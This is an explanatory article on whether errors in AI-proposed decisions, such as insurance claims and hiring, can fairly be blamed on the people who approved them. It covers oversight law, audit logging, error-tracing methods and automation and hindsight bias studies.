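# Attributing later errors to the people who approved AI-assisted decisions

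## What does an approver of AI outputs do, and why trace errors back to one?

Many organisations let an AI system propose decisions but require a person, the approver, to sign off on each one before it takes effect. This arrangement suits work that involves many decisions, each important to somebody, such as which insurance claims to pay or which job applicants to interview. In practice, approvers have other titles, such as claims handler or hiring manager, and approving may be their whole job or a small part of it.

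When an AI-assisted decision turns out to be wrong, the organisation can often look up who approved it. Some organisations only correct the decision. Others count the errors each person approved, rank the approvers, and accuse those ranked worst of rubber-stamping, which means approving without examining the case. Whether an error count can support that accusation is partly a legal question and largely a statistical one, and both depend on exactly what an approver does.

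### From proposal to outcome

The AI system receives a case and produces an output, such as a recommendation to pay a claim or reject an applicant. The approver sees the output along with supporting material, which may be the full file or only a score. The approver then either approves the output or overrides it, which means rejecting or changing it. The decision then takes effect, and a payment or letter goes out.

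People find out only later, if at all, whether the decision was right. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused may complain within the week, but one who was paid too much has little reason to report it. An applicant who never got an interview cannot show how well she would have done the job.

The AI's output is either right or wrong, and the approver either lets it through or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

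| | Approver approves | Approver overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is correct** | Correct approval | False override |
| **AI output is wrong** | Passed error | Detected error |

People who trace errors to approvers mostly look for passed errors, where the AI made a mistake and the approver let it through. A false override, where the approver rejects a correct output, can also lead to a wrong decision under the approver's name, but in that case the approver introduced the mistake. An approver may also detect an error and correct it badly, for example by noticing that a proposed payout is too low and raising it to a figure that is too high.

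Two rates describe an approver's work. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the approver overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs they override. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who overrides everything detects every error. The detection rate minus the false override rate, called discrimination or J, is zero when overrides are unrelated to whether the AI is wrong.

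In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI system reads each claim and proposes a payment or a refusal, and a claims handler must approve the proposal. Some claims are routine, like a cracked windscreen, while others are complex, like a house fire whose cause is disputed. The AI is wrong on 1% of the routine claims and 10% of the complex ones.

Suppose one approver at this insurer handles 1,000 complex claims. The AI is wrong on 100 of them and right on 900. She overrides 60 of the wrong outputs and 45 of the correct ones, so her detection rate is 60% and her false override rate is 5%. She approves the other 40 wrong outputs. If the 1,000 claims had been routine, the AI would have made only 10 errors.

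The insurer only ever sees some of these figures. It sees the 105 overrides and 895 approvals, and over the following months or years it learns of whichever of the 40 approved errors come to light.

### Why organisations look up the approver

The most common reason to trace an error to its approver is to correct it and others like it. Once the insurer knows that it wrongly refused one fire claim, it wants to find similar refusals, and the person who approved that one may remember what the screen displayed and why it seemed convincing. The approvers' names also help the insurer locate the fault. If a dozen approvers made the same mistake, the insurer should probably check the AI system first.

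Tracing errors can also show what training an approver needs. An approver who mostly misses errors in water-damage claims may need an afternoon with someone who knows plumbing. Weak evidence linking the errors to the approver is acceptable for this purpose, because a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon.

Evidence that justifies a training session can be far too weak to justify discipline, because a warning, a lost bonus or a dismissal does lasting harm to someone who may have done nothing wrong. Liability raises the stakes further. When a claimant sues or a regulator investigates, the organisation has to explain how the decision was made, and it may find it convenient to blame an individual rather than itself or the software vendor.

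Tracing errors to approvers can also help an organisation show that its approvers actually review AI outputs. It may have to prove this under legal rules that apply only where no human really made the decision, or under rules that require human oversight.

### The legal reasons for human review

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets oversight requirements for providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system or put it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of July 2026, lists what the system's design must allow its overseers to do. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people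 remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs it generates for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires anyone to count errors per overseer or to rank people.

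Neither applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses including education and asylum, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to safety law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The invented insurer would first have to check whether its claims system falls under either annex.

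Even when the duties apply, enforcing them will be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that legal proceedings usually concern one oversight failure, and a single decision can rarely show that automation bias was at work. For many decisions, nobody knows the correct answer, so the overseer can't be judged against it. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions, with the help of documentation and records. They also note that the Act gives the provider the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls several of its causes, such as workload. They seem right about this mismatch, and it is a reason not to treat an approved error as a purely personal failing.

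Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision can fall under the article even if a human signed it. In SCHUFA, a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the case, a decision can meet that test even when the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. They add that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision.

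Fines for unlawful automated decisions can be large. The European Data Protection Board's October 2026 notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports the Dutch authority's finding that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so no approver's diligence was in question. But *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber has since said people now take part in such decisions. A company that says so may one day have to prove it, and the obvious evidence to offer first is a record of who approved what.

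The United Kingdom replaced its version of the rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make many such decisions, but when the effects are significant they must give the person safeguards, including information about the decision, a way to contest it and human intervention. These particular duties do not apply if the human involvement is meaningful, so employers have a motive to believe that their approvers are really reviewing.

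### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tested that belief before becoming the Information Commission in autumn 2026. It spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Thirty employers are too few to give a national rate, so the finding is more useful for showing how human involvement failed.

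Most of these employers thought that their tools only supported decisions. The tools scored candidates for "fit", and hiring managers viewed the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who went forward. On paper, a human made the decision about every candidate. The ICO's findings on *Meaningful human involvement* report frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

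The ICO illustrates the pattern with a case study in which a tool rates each job candidate red, amber or green, and the recruiting manager can open everyone's score and answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions in law. In a contrasting example, the ICO finds meaningful involvement where a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and responses, with CVs and other material to hand, before deciding.

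The ICO distinguishes a person who can exercise real influence before the decision applies and "has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it" from one who simply applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate. The manager in the case study had access, and presumably authority, but considered whether the result was appropriate for only some of the candidates. In the same week and with the same tool, the manager genuinely reviewed green candidates and rubber-stamped red ones. The labels "reviewer" and "rubber stamp" therefore describe individual decisions, and an organisation that applies either one to a person is generalising.

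The legal verdict depends on the manager's conduct, which a count of passed errors does not measure. If the tool had been right that every red candidate was unsuitable, the manager would have passed no errors, but the rejections would still have been solely automated. A recruiter who reads every file carefully, on the other hand, will let some of the tool's mistakes through.

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a reviewer needs suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic and limitations, and has to act before the decision reaches the individual; ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

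This guidance is very probably still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected a final text in the summer. The ICO's own work plan, *Technology*, scheduled it for "Winter 2026". In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Employers therefore have a statute in force and the regulator's published view of what it means, but no settled guidance on how to show that a review was real.

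### What a name on an approval establishes

An organisation with all these reasons to record its approvers will end up with a name beside every decision. The name shows who signed, but not what that person read, what a careful reader would have found in the file, or how many similar errors the same person stopped.

Eight months after the approver reviewed the 1,000 complex claims, a customer wins an appeal, and the insurer finds the approver's name on the refusal. The claim is one of the 40 errors she passed. Nobody is looking at the 60 she detected, because they led to no such appeals or inquiry. She may have missed a plain contradiction in the file, or the decisive document may have arrived after she signed. A colleague who approved the same refusal without opening the file would have left an identical entry in the record.

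## How is a later error linked to the person who approved the decision?

To identify who approved the wrongly refused fire claim, the insurer had to match the record of the approval with the result of the customer's appeal, recorded eight months later. Different departments often keep such records in different systems. Tracing an appeal back to an approver means following a chain of smaller records, and a gap anywhere in that chain can lead to attributing the error to the wrong person.

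### The chain of records

| Record | Why the insurer needs it |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | One fire can produce several claims, and one claim several decisions |
| Model version | A fault in one version of the AI affects everyone who used it |
| Output and evidence shown | An approver can only judge what was available to them |
| Approver's identity | Colleagues may share a login or a queue |
| Time of approval | The file may have grown since |
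| Action taken | An approval, a rejection and a small correction mean different things |
| Later edits | Someone else may have changed the decision afterwards |
| Finding of error | The insurer has to know what was wrong, who found it, and when |

The record of what evidence the approver saw is probably the one most often incomplete. A name, a time and a click are easy to log, but the approver's screen may have combined a score, a summary and three documents, one of which somebody has since replaced. A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that current logs mainly record system events such as inputs, outputs and model versions, but many serious failures come from how people divide the work and exercise oversight.

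Approvals also tend to be recorded with less explanation than overrides. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that disagreeing with a system may take more justification than agreeing with it. Every error that gets past a reviewer was approved, so the log is likely to contain the least explanation for the decisions that people later want to explain.

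The finding of error can include just as little detail. An appeals officer may write "appeal allowed" and pay the customer without noting whether the AI's proposal was wrong when the approver saw it or whether a new document changed the outcome.

### What the rules ask organisations to log

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, support post-market monitoring, and track how the system operates in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It doesn't expressly require a recruitment system to log which manager approved a rejection.

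Spain's AI supervisor asks for more in its non-binding guideline on human oversight. AESIA (2025) says the system should record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. An organisation that keeps only the final decision can't tell whether the approver accepted the AI's proposal or changed it, so it can't calculate a detection rate or a false override rate.

A companion guide on record-keeping, also from AESIA (2025), suggests fields that cover most of the chain: a unique identifier, the user's identity, the time of each action, the model and its version, the inputs and outputs, and links to related records. Its example for a system that helps decide promotions adds the assessors' notes and the justification for each decision. An insurer with all these fields would still need to check that the logged output matches what the approver had on screen.

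The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist that also covers what happens after a decision. According to DLA Piper, the measures include decision logs, override frequency, appeal mechanisms, sample reviews and root-cause analysis after failures. The firm suggests that buyers of AI systems ask whether they could use the logs to reconstruct how a decision was made.

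### How errors come to light

Even a complete log doesn't show which decisions were wrong until somebody finds the errors, and the people most likely to look are those the decision hurt. Appeals therefore mostly reveal wrong refusals, and only come from people who have a right to appeal, know about it and have the time. Complaints cover more kinds of decision because anyone can complain, but a customer whose complicated settlement was slightly too low may never notice.

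Incidents are events with visible harm, such as a series of payments to a fraud ring or a newspaper story about a family refused after a fire. They expose severe errors but not small ones. They also prompt searches, which find errors only in the decisions people choose to check. If the insurer responds to one bad refusal by reopening every decision its approver signed, her error count will rise even if her colleagues approved just as many errors.

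Random-sample audits avoid this problem because they recheck decisions whether or not anyone has objected to them. Every decision in the pool has a known chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample can be used to estimate the error rate in the pool. This makes audits the best of these sources for comparing approvers, provided the pool includes all their decisions.

Audits have limits too. They cost a lot per error found because most decisions turn out to be right. Auditors who only reread the file will miss anything it leaves out. Some decisions, such as rejecting a job applicant, have no later outcome to check against.

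Suppose two approvers at the insurer, Ana and Ben, each handle 1,000 claims and let 20 errors through. Ana mostly receives proposed refusals, and 50% of her cases can be appealed. Ben mostly receives proposed payments, and only 10% of his cases can be appealed. Assume that errors are equally common in cases that can be appealed and cases that can't, and that every customer who can appeal an error does so and wins.

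| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed | 20 | 20 |
| Share of cases that are appealable | 50% | 10% |
| Errors found through appeals | 10 | 2 |
| Errors expected in a random audit of 200 claims | 4 | 4 |

Appeals make Ana look five times as error-prone as Ben. The audit finds fewer of her errors than appeals do, but on average it gives the same result for both people. A single audit of this size could easily find 2 errors for one of them and 6 for the other by chance, so it would be weak evidence about either person.

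The insurer could try to correct the appeal counts by dividing each by the appealable share. This works here because 10 divided by 0.5 and 2 divided by 0.1 both give 20. But the calculation needs the share of *errors* that are appealable, and the insurer knows only the share of *cases*. It also assumes that everyone who can appeal does. Ben's estimate is based on only two appeals, so one more would raise it from 20 to 30.

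If a manager trusts the raw counts and has all of Ana's claims rechecked, the other 10 errors will turn up. The record will then show 20 errors for Ana and 2 for Ben, and the manager will feel vindicated.

### Why recent approvals look clean

Errors take time to surface, so an approver's latest work nearly always looks better than it is. Suppose that, of the insurer's errors that are eventually found, a quarter are found within six months of approval, half within a year and all within two years. An approver who passed 20 of these errors two years ago now has all 20 on record, while a newcomer who passed 20 similar errors six months ago has only 5.

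Because of the same delay, any recent change, such as a new version of the AI or last month's training course, will seem to have reduced errors until the appeals arrive. Insurers have the same problem in their accounts, so they set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.

A fairer comparison gives every approval the same time to go wrong. The insurer could count only the errors found within 12 months of approval and leave out any approval less than 12 months old. This would exclude the past year's work, which managers usually most want to know about. The comparison would still be uneven if errors on one approver's cases took longer to surface, as they might with building repairs that fail after two winters.

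Logs may also be deleted before an error surfaces. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. In the invented example, three quarters of the errors surface later than that, so an insurer that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of what the approver saw in those cases. AESIA advises organisations to set retention periods by what they need the records for, subject to data protection law, and to keep records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises their destruction.

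### Tracing software defects to a change and its reviewer

Software engineers have been tracing errors to their origins automatically for two decades. Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes to the code, each with an author, a date and a short message. When a commit fixes a bug, the SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, looks for the earlier commit that introduced the bug.

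*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes how SZZ traces a bug to the commits suspected of introducing it. SZZ matches commits to bug reports to identify the fixes. For each line of code that a fix removed or altered, it finds the commit that last changed that line. It then drops most suspected commits dated after the bug report. If the project requires code review, the review record for a remaining commit shows who approved it.

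The method can fail at the first step. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which half of the commits that SZZ classified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, because people had filed requests for improvements as bugs. An insurer would make the same mistake if it treated every successful appeal as an AI error.

Tracing the lines causes further problems. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) notes that a fix may delete lines unrelated to the bug, which wrongly implicates the commits that wrote them. If a fix only adds lines, such as a forgotten safety check, SZZ has nothing to trace.

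Since 2013, Linux developers have labelled their fixes with the commit that caused the bug. Lyu and colleagues used 76,046 of these pairs to test six versions of SZZ, an algorithm that tries to trace a fix back to the commit that caused the bug. Between 40% and 60% of the commits that the tools identified had caused the bug, and the tools found between 40% and 60% of all the bug-causing commits. SZZ's design made it unable to trace more than one fix in six. Over 13% of the bug-causing commits had no file in common with the fix. In one case, a programmer changed a constant that several files shared and forgot to update one of them, so the later fix was in a file that the original commit had not changed.

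Some estimates of accuracy are worse. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) cites a manual check of 86 bugs in which only 24% of the blamed commits had actually introduced the bug. That check counted only the first commit involved in each bug, a strict standard that lowers the figure.

Many case-management databases have a "last modified by" field. Using it to find the responsible person repeats SZZ's central assumption, that the latest change introduced the error. The last person to edit a record may only have corrected a postcode. When Lyu and colleagues followed the whole history of each line of code instead of stopping at the latest change, they recovered 3,115 of 17,552 traceable cases that the tools had missed. The longer search also flags more commits that did not introduce the error.

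AI agents are now much better than older rule-based tools at finding the commit that introduced a bug. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 79 bug fixes, with internet access blocked and clues to the bug's source removed from the fix messages. The paper scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged commits that had introduced the bug with the share of bug-introducing commits found. The rule-based tools scored between 0.33 and 0.50. The basic version of SZZ flagged 186 commits, 52 of them correctly. Claude Code scored 0.77, usually by searching the commit history for likely candidates and then inspecting them.

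Claude Code disagreed with the reference answers, which came from the developers themselves, on 22 of the 79 fixes. Kondo and colleagues judged that the agent was wrong in 6 of these cases and the developers in 7, and that the answer was ambiguous or incomplete in the other 9. So even people who knew the code had sometimes blamed the wrong commit. After the researchers corrected four answers and dropped 12 cases, the agent's score rose to 0.94, but that score is inflated because the agent had disagreed with the reference in all 12 dropped cases.

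An organisation can't tell from a tracing tool's good average score which errors the tool will misattribute. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) provides 279 artificial code histories in which the commit that introduced the bug is known, so users can see which kinds of history a tool gets wrong. The insurer could test its own process in a similar way by tracing a few errors whose origin it already knows.

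Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, traced security defects in Google's Chromium OS to the reviewers who had approved the code. They started with 591 fixed defects and excluded fixes whose reviews were not in the project's own review system, which left 239. Using a modified SZZ and checking every result manually, they linked these to 374 commits and the reviews that had approved them. They then compared those reviews with 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect.

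Reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a defect, which Paul and colleagues call surprising. Their model accounted for some features of each change, such as how many directories it touched, but experienced reviewers may still receive the changes whose flaws are hardest to see. The result therefore doesn't show that experience makes people careless. The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for security keywords and the missed ones in a bug tracker, so 516 out of 890 isn't a detection rate.

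### Peer review in radiology

Radiologists in the United States have a system, RADPEER, for scoring each other's past work. The American College of Radiology (ACR) developed this kind of scored review in 2000, according to its *Peer Learning FAQs*. Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues count more than 18,000 participating radiologists in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*.

When radiologists read a patient's new scan, they also look at an earlier one and score the colleague who reported on it. According to *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss, and 3 a miss that the colleague should have avoided. Radiologists therefore use a single score both to record an error and to judge the colleague, when they already know more about the patient than the colleague did.

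Cases are supposed to be selected at random, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that some radiologists use the first two after lunch. But a case qualifies only if the patient has had an earlier scan. This excludes patients who never come back, perhaps because the first radiologist missed something and they went elsewhere or died, so even a random sample of qualifying cases doesn't represent all patients.

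Another weakness is that reviewers may under-report colleagues' errors. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports criticism that RADPEER and similar programmes find fewer serious discrepancies than expected, which some attribute to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. In blinded studies, radiologists disagree on as many as 30% of cases or more. Part of the gap arises because those studies contain more abnormal scans, and most disagreements concern a missed abnormality.

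*Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* describes ordinary hospital work in which consultants' final reports differed from trainees' drafts for 14% of 1,250 CT scans. Trainees presumably make more errors than qualified radiologists, so that figure isn't a benchmark for RADPEER either.

Reviewers also disagree about how serious a known error is. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists scored the same 25 discrepant cases without knowing who had made the original reports. Their agreement ranged from slight to fair. A radiologist's record can therefore depend heavily on who scored the cases.

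Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports the argument by Jason Itri and colleagues that random review is a poor way to find diagnostic errors and that other ways of selecting cases could find far more. They are probably right if the aim is to learn from mistakes. But errors that colleagues choose to submit can't be used to compare individual radiologists, because the count depends on who submits what. In June 2026, the ACR's *RADPEER* page advertised RADPEER QI, a replacement planned for that summer that combines scored review with shared learning from cases.

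### Quality control of food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has the most thorough audit of these systems. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the process. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information, then work out what each payment should have been. They count a difference as a payment error if it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024.

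For each error, the auditors record which part of the case was wrong and what caused it. They code a mistyped wage under the element "wages and salaries", with a cause in the data-entry category. If the agency ignored housing costs that the household had reported, the cause is "reported information disregarded or not applied". Income from a job the applicant never mentioned also counts as an error, even though the caseworker had no document that would have revealed it.

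An insurer could adopt this practice with little effort by assigning a cause code to every discovered error. The codes would separate cases where the file contradicted the AI's output from those where nothing in the file could have warned the approver. They can't determine whether a particular approver should have noticed the error.

The SNAP audit misses errors smaller than the tolerance, and it misses people the agency wrongly refused because it samples only people receiving benefits. The public data files also leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so the error rates that Chohlas-Wood calculates from them are generally a few percentage points below the official ones.

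A new law may make the error counts harder to trust. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Each state's own auditors do the reviews used to calculate its rate, so the state will have a strong financial interest in how they classify doubtful cases.

### Several approvers, and changes after approval

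Many decisions have more than one approver. Under SNAP's preauthorisation review, an experienced colleague checks a caseworker's decision before any benefit goes out. In one case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, these reviewers spent under five minutes per case and checked only income. If someone later found an error in housing costs, the reviewer's name would be on the case, although nobody had asked them to check those costs.

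If the insurer counts a shared error against everyone who signed, its approvers' error counts will add up to more than the number of errors the AI made. If it splits the error equally, it treats someone who checked one field like someone who checked the whole file. It makes more sense to log what each person had to check and to count an error only against those whose task covered it. The log should also show the order in which people signed, because a second approver who can see the first signature may rely on it.

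One error can also have several origins. In the Chromium OS study, the 239 security defects were traced to 374 commits, each with its own review.

Changes made after approval can make it unclear where an error came from. In four of the cases that Kondo and colleagues examined, an early commit contained a hidden flaw that did no harm until a later commit changed how the program used that code. The developers and the AI agent disagreed about which commit to blame. When the researchers ran the same test on each version, it passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. This showed that the later commit had triggered the bug, but not that the earlier code was sound.

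At the insurer, a payment might be correct when Ana approves it and become wrong when a colleague changes the policy limit. To check for this, the insurer needs an uneditable copy of the case as it stood when she approved it. If the error isn't in that copy, Ana didn't pass it, even if the database shows it beside her name.

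## When does a passed error count as the approver's failure?

Suppose the saved copy of the fire claim shows that the refusal was already wrong when the approver signed it. She did pass an error. The insurer still has to decide whether to hold it against her, and arguments about that tend to run three claims together:

1. The approver signed the decision.
2. She could have stopped the error.
3. A competent approver with the same information, time and authority would have stopped it.

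Her signature is on her correct approvals too, so it can't separate good work from bad.

An approver could nearly always have stopped the error, so that alone doesn't show she was at fault. In the earlier example of 1,000 complex claims, overriding every output would have caught all 40 of the errors she passed, but it would also have thrown out the 855 correct outputs she approved. She could also have phoned every customer and every fire investigator, but that would have taken months. Whether she could have stopped the error matters most when she couldn't, because an approver with no power to override, or no way to learn that the output was wrong, can't be at fault for letting it through.

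Only a comparison with competent approvers can support blaming an approver for a passed error. If competent people in her position would have caught the error, her own work probably explains why it passed. If they would have missed it too, the customer would have received the same wrong refusal whoever was on duty, and warning this approver will not help the next customer.

### When the screen leaves out the decisive document

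Say the AI proposed refusing the fire claim because an investigator suspected arson. A laboratory then tested the debris and found an electrical fault. Its report reached the insurer a week before the approval but went into a separate archive. The approver's screen showed only the AI's summary and the investigator's report.

The approver who signed the refusal could have stopped it with a two-minute search of the archive. But nothing on the screen suggested that a search was needed, and nobody at this insurer searches the archive for every claim. A competent colleague would have signed too, so the fault lies with whoever decided what the screen would show.

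Small changes to the facts alter the answer, although her signature is on the refusal in every version.

| Where the laboratory report was | Could she have stopped the error? | Would a competent approver have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet written | No | No |
| In the archive, with no sign of it on screen | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| In the archive, with "laboratory test ordered" on screen | Yes | Probably |
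| On the screen | Yes | Almost certainly |

Suppose the report was hidden in the archive and the approver hadn't read even the two documents in front of her. The insurer could fairly criticise her for not reading them, but it couldn't blame her for this error, because reading them would not have prevented it.

Whether a competent approver "would" have caught an error is also a matter of probability. If nine in ten competent approvers would catch it, missing it is a lapse, although a competent person who meets ten such errors will still miss one on average. If three in ten would catch it, missing it is almost no evidence of incompetence. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reports that studies of hospital deaths mostly use the civil courts' threshold of more than 50%. That threshold is low for discipline, because an approver could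 be punished for missing an error that 45% of her colleagues would also have missed.

### What competent people miss

Managers may picture a competent approver as someone who catches nearly everything. Experiments with medical staff suggest otherwise.

In a randomised trial published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that got steadily worse. Participants were told that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The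 rest had to commit to their own answer before seeing the recommendation, a technique called cognitive forcing, and could then revise their answer.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants could answer correctly only by overriding it. They therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block and passed the other 42%. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

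Cognitive forcing, which made people answer before seeing the AI's advice, didn't help. In the last of the four blocks, these people scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so some of them must have had the right answer and then changed it.

The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, and they can't say how much that contributed to the result. The blocks also always came in the same order, and real systems seldom collapse this fast. Even so, the trial shows why an employer should decide what counts as successful oversight before judging anyone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two definitions. Either the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants working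 with the AI did worse than the AI alone when it was good, and worse than unaided people when it was poor.

Experience offers some protection, but not always much. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

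| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced experts gave mostly wrong ratings. A manager who called one of those mistakes incompetent would have to say the same of most of the experts' other ratings in such cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the percentages won't carry over to ordinary practice because the AI was simulated.

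*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same images with and without a commercial AI product. Of 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it six weeks later. But they correctly cleared more of the AI's false alarms when they used it, 39% compared with 21% without it. The sample is tiny, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study.

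The drop from 71% to 39% matters for anyone setting a benchmark. An insurer might test whether an error was catchable by giving the old file to a colleague without the AI's proposal. But the approver had seen that proposal, and it may have steered her away from the answer. "The same information" has to include the AI's output, or the comparison will be too harsh on the approver.

An AI's errors don't always sway experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, very experienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 ratings, the same number as without the AI. For inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 of 30 without the AI to 7 with it. The benchmark evidently depends on the task and the people doing it, so an organisation would have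 to measure it on its own cases with its own staff.

### Judging a decision after it has gone wrong

Someone also has to decide what a competent approver would have done, and that person usually knows how the case ended. This knowledge distorts their judgement. Hindsight bias makes an error look more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it turned out badly, even to someone who has exactly the information the decision maker had.

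Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias by asking people to rate medical decisions and monetary gambles. Participants rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant facts available to the decision maker. Those who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

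Professional knowledge doesn't stop people from judging the same decision more harshly when its outcome is worse. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. The link between worse outcomes and harsher ratings was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

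Every patient in that experiment was injured, so it measures only the effect of the injury's severity. Knowing that anything went wrong at all may have a further effect. At the insurer, one family whose claim is wrongly refused might borrow from relatives while another loses its home. Reviewers will probably judge the second family's approver more harshly, even if the two approvers saw identical files.

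The usual remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers. PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, has published advice that independent reviewers should assess the process of care without knowing the patient's outcome. This is difficult with passed errors, because anyone given a single old claim to re-examine will guess that something went wrong with it. A blind second review therefore has to include ordinary cases too.

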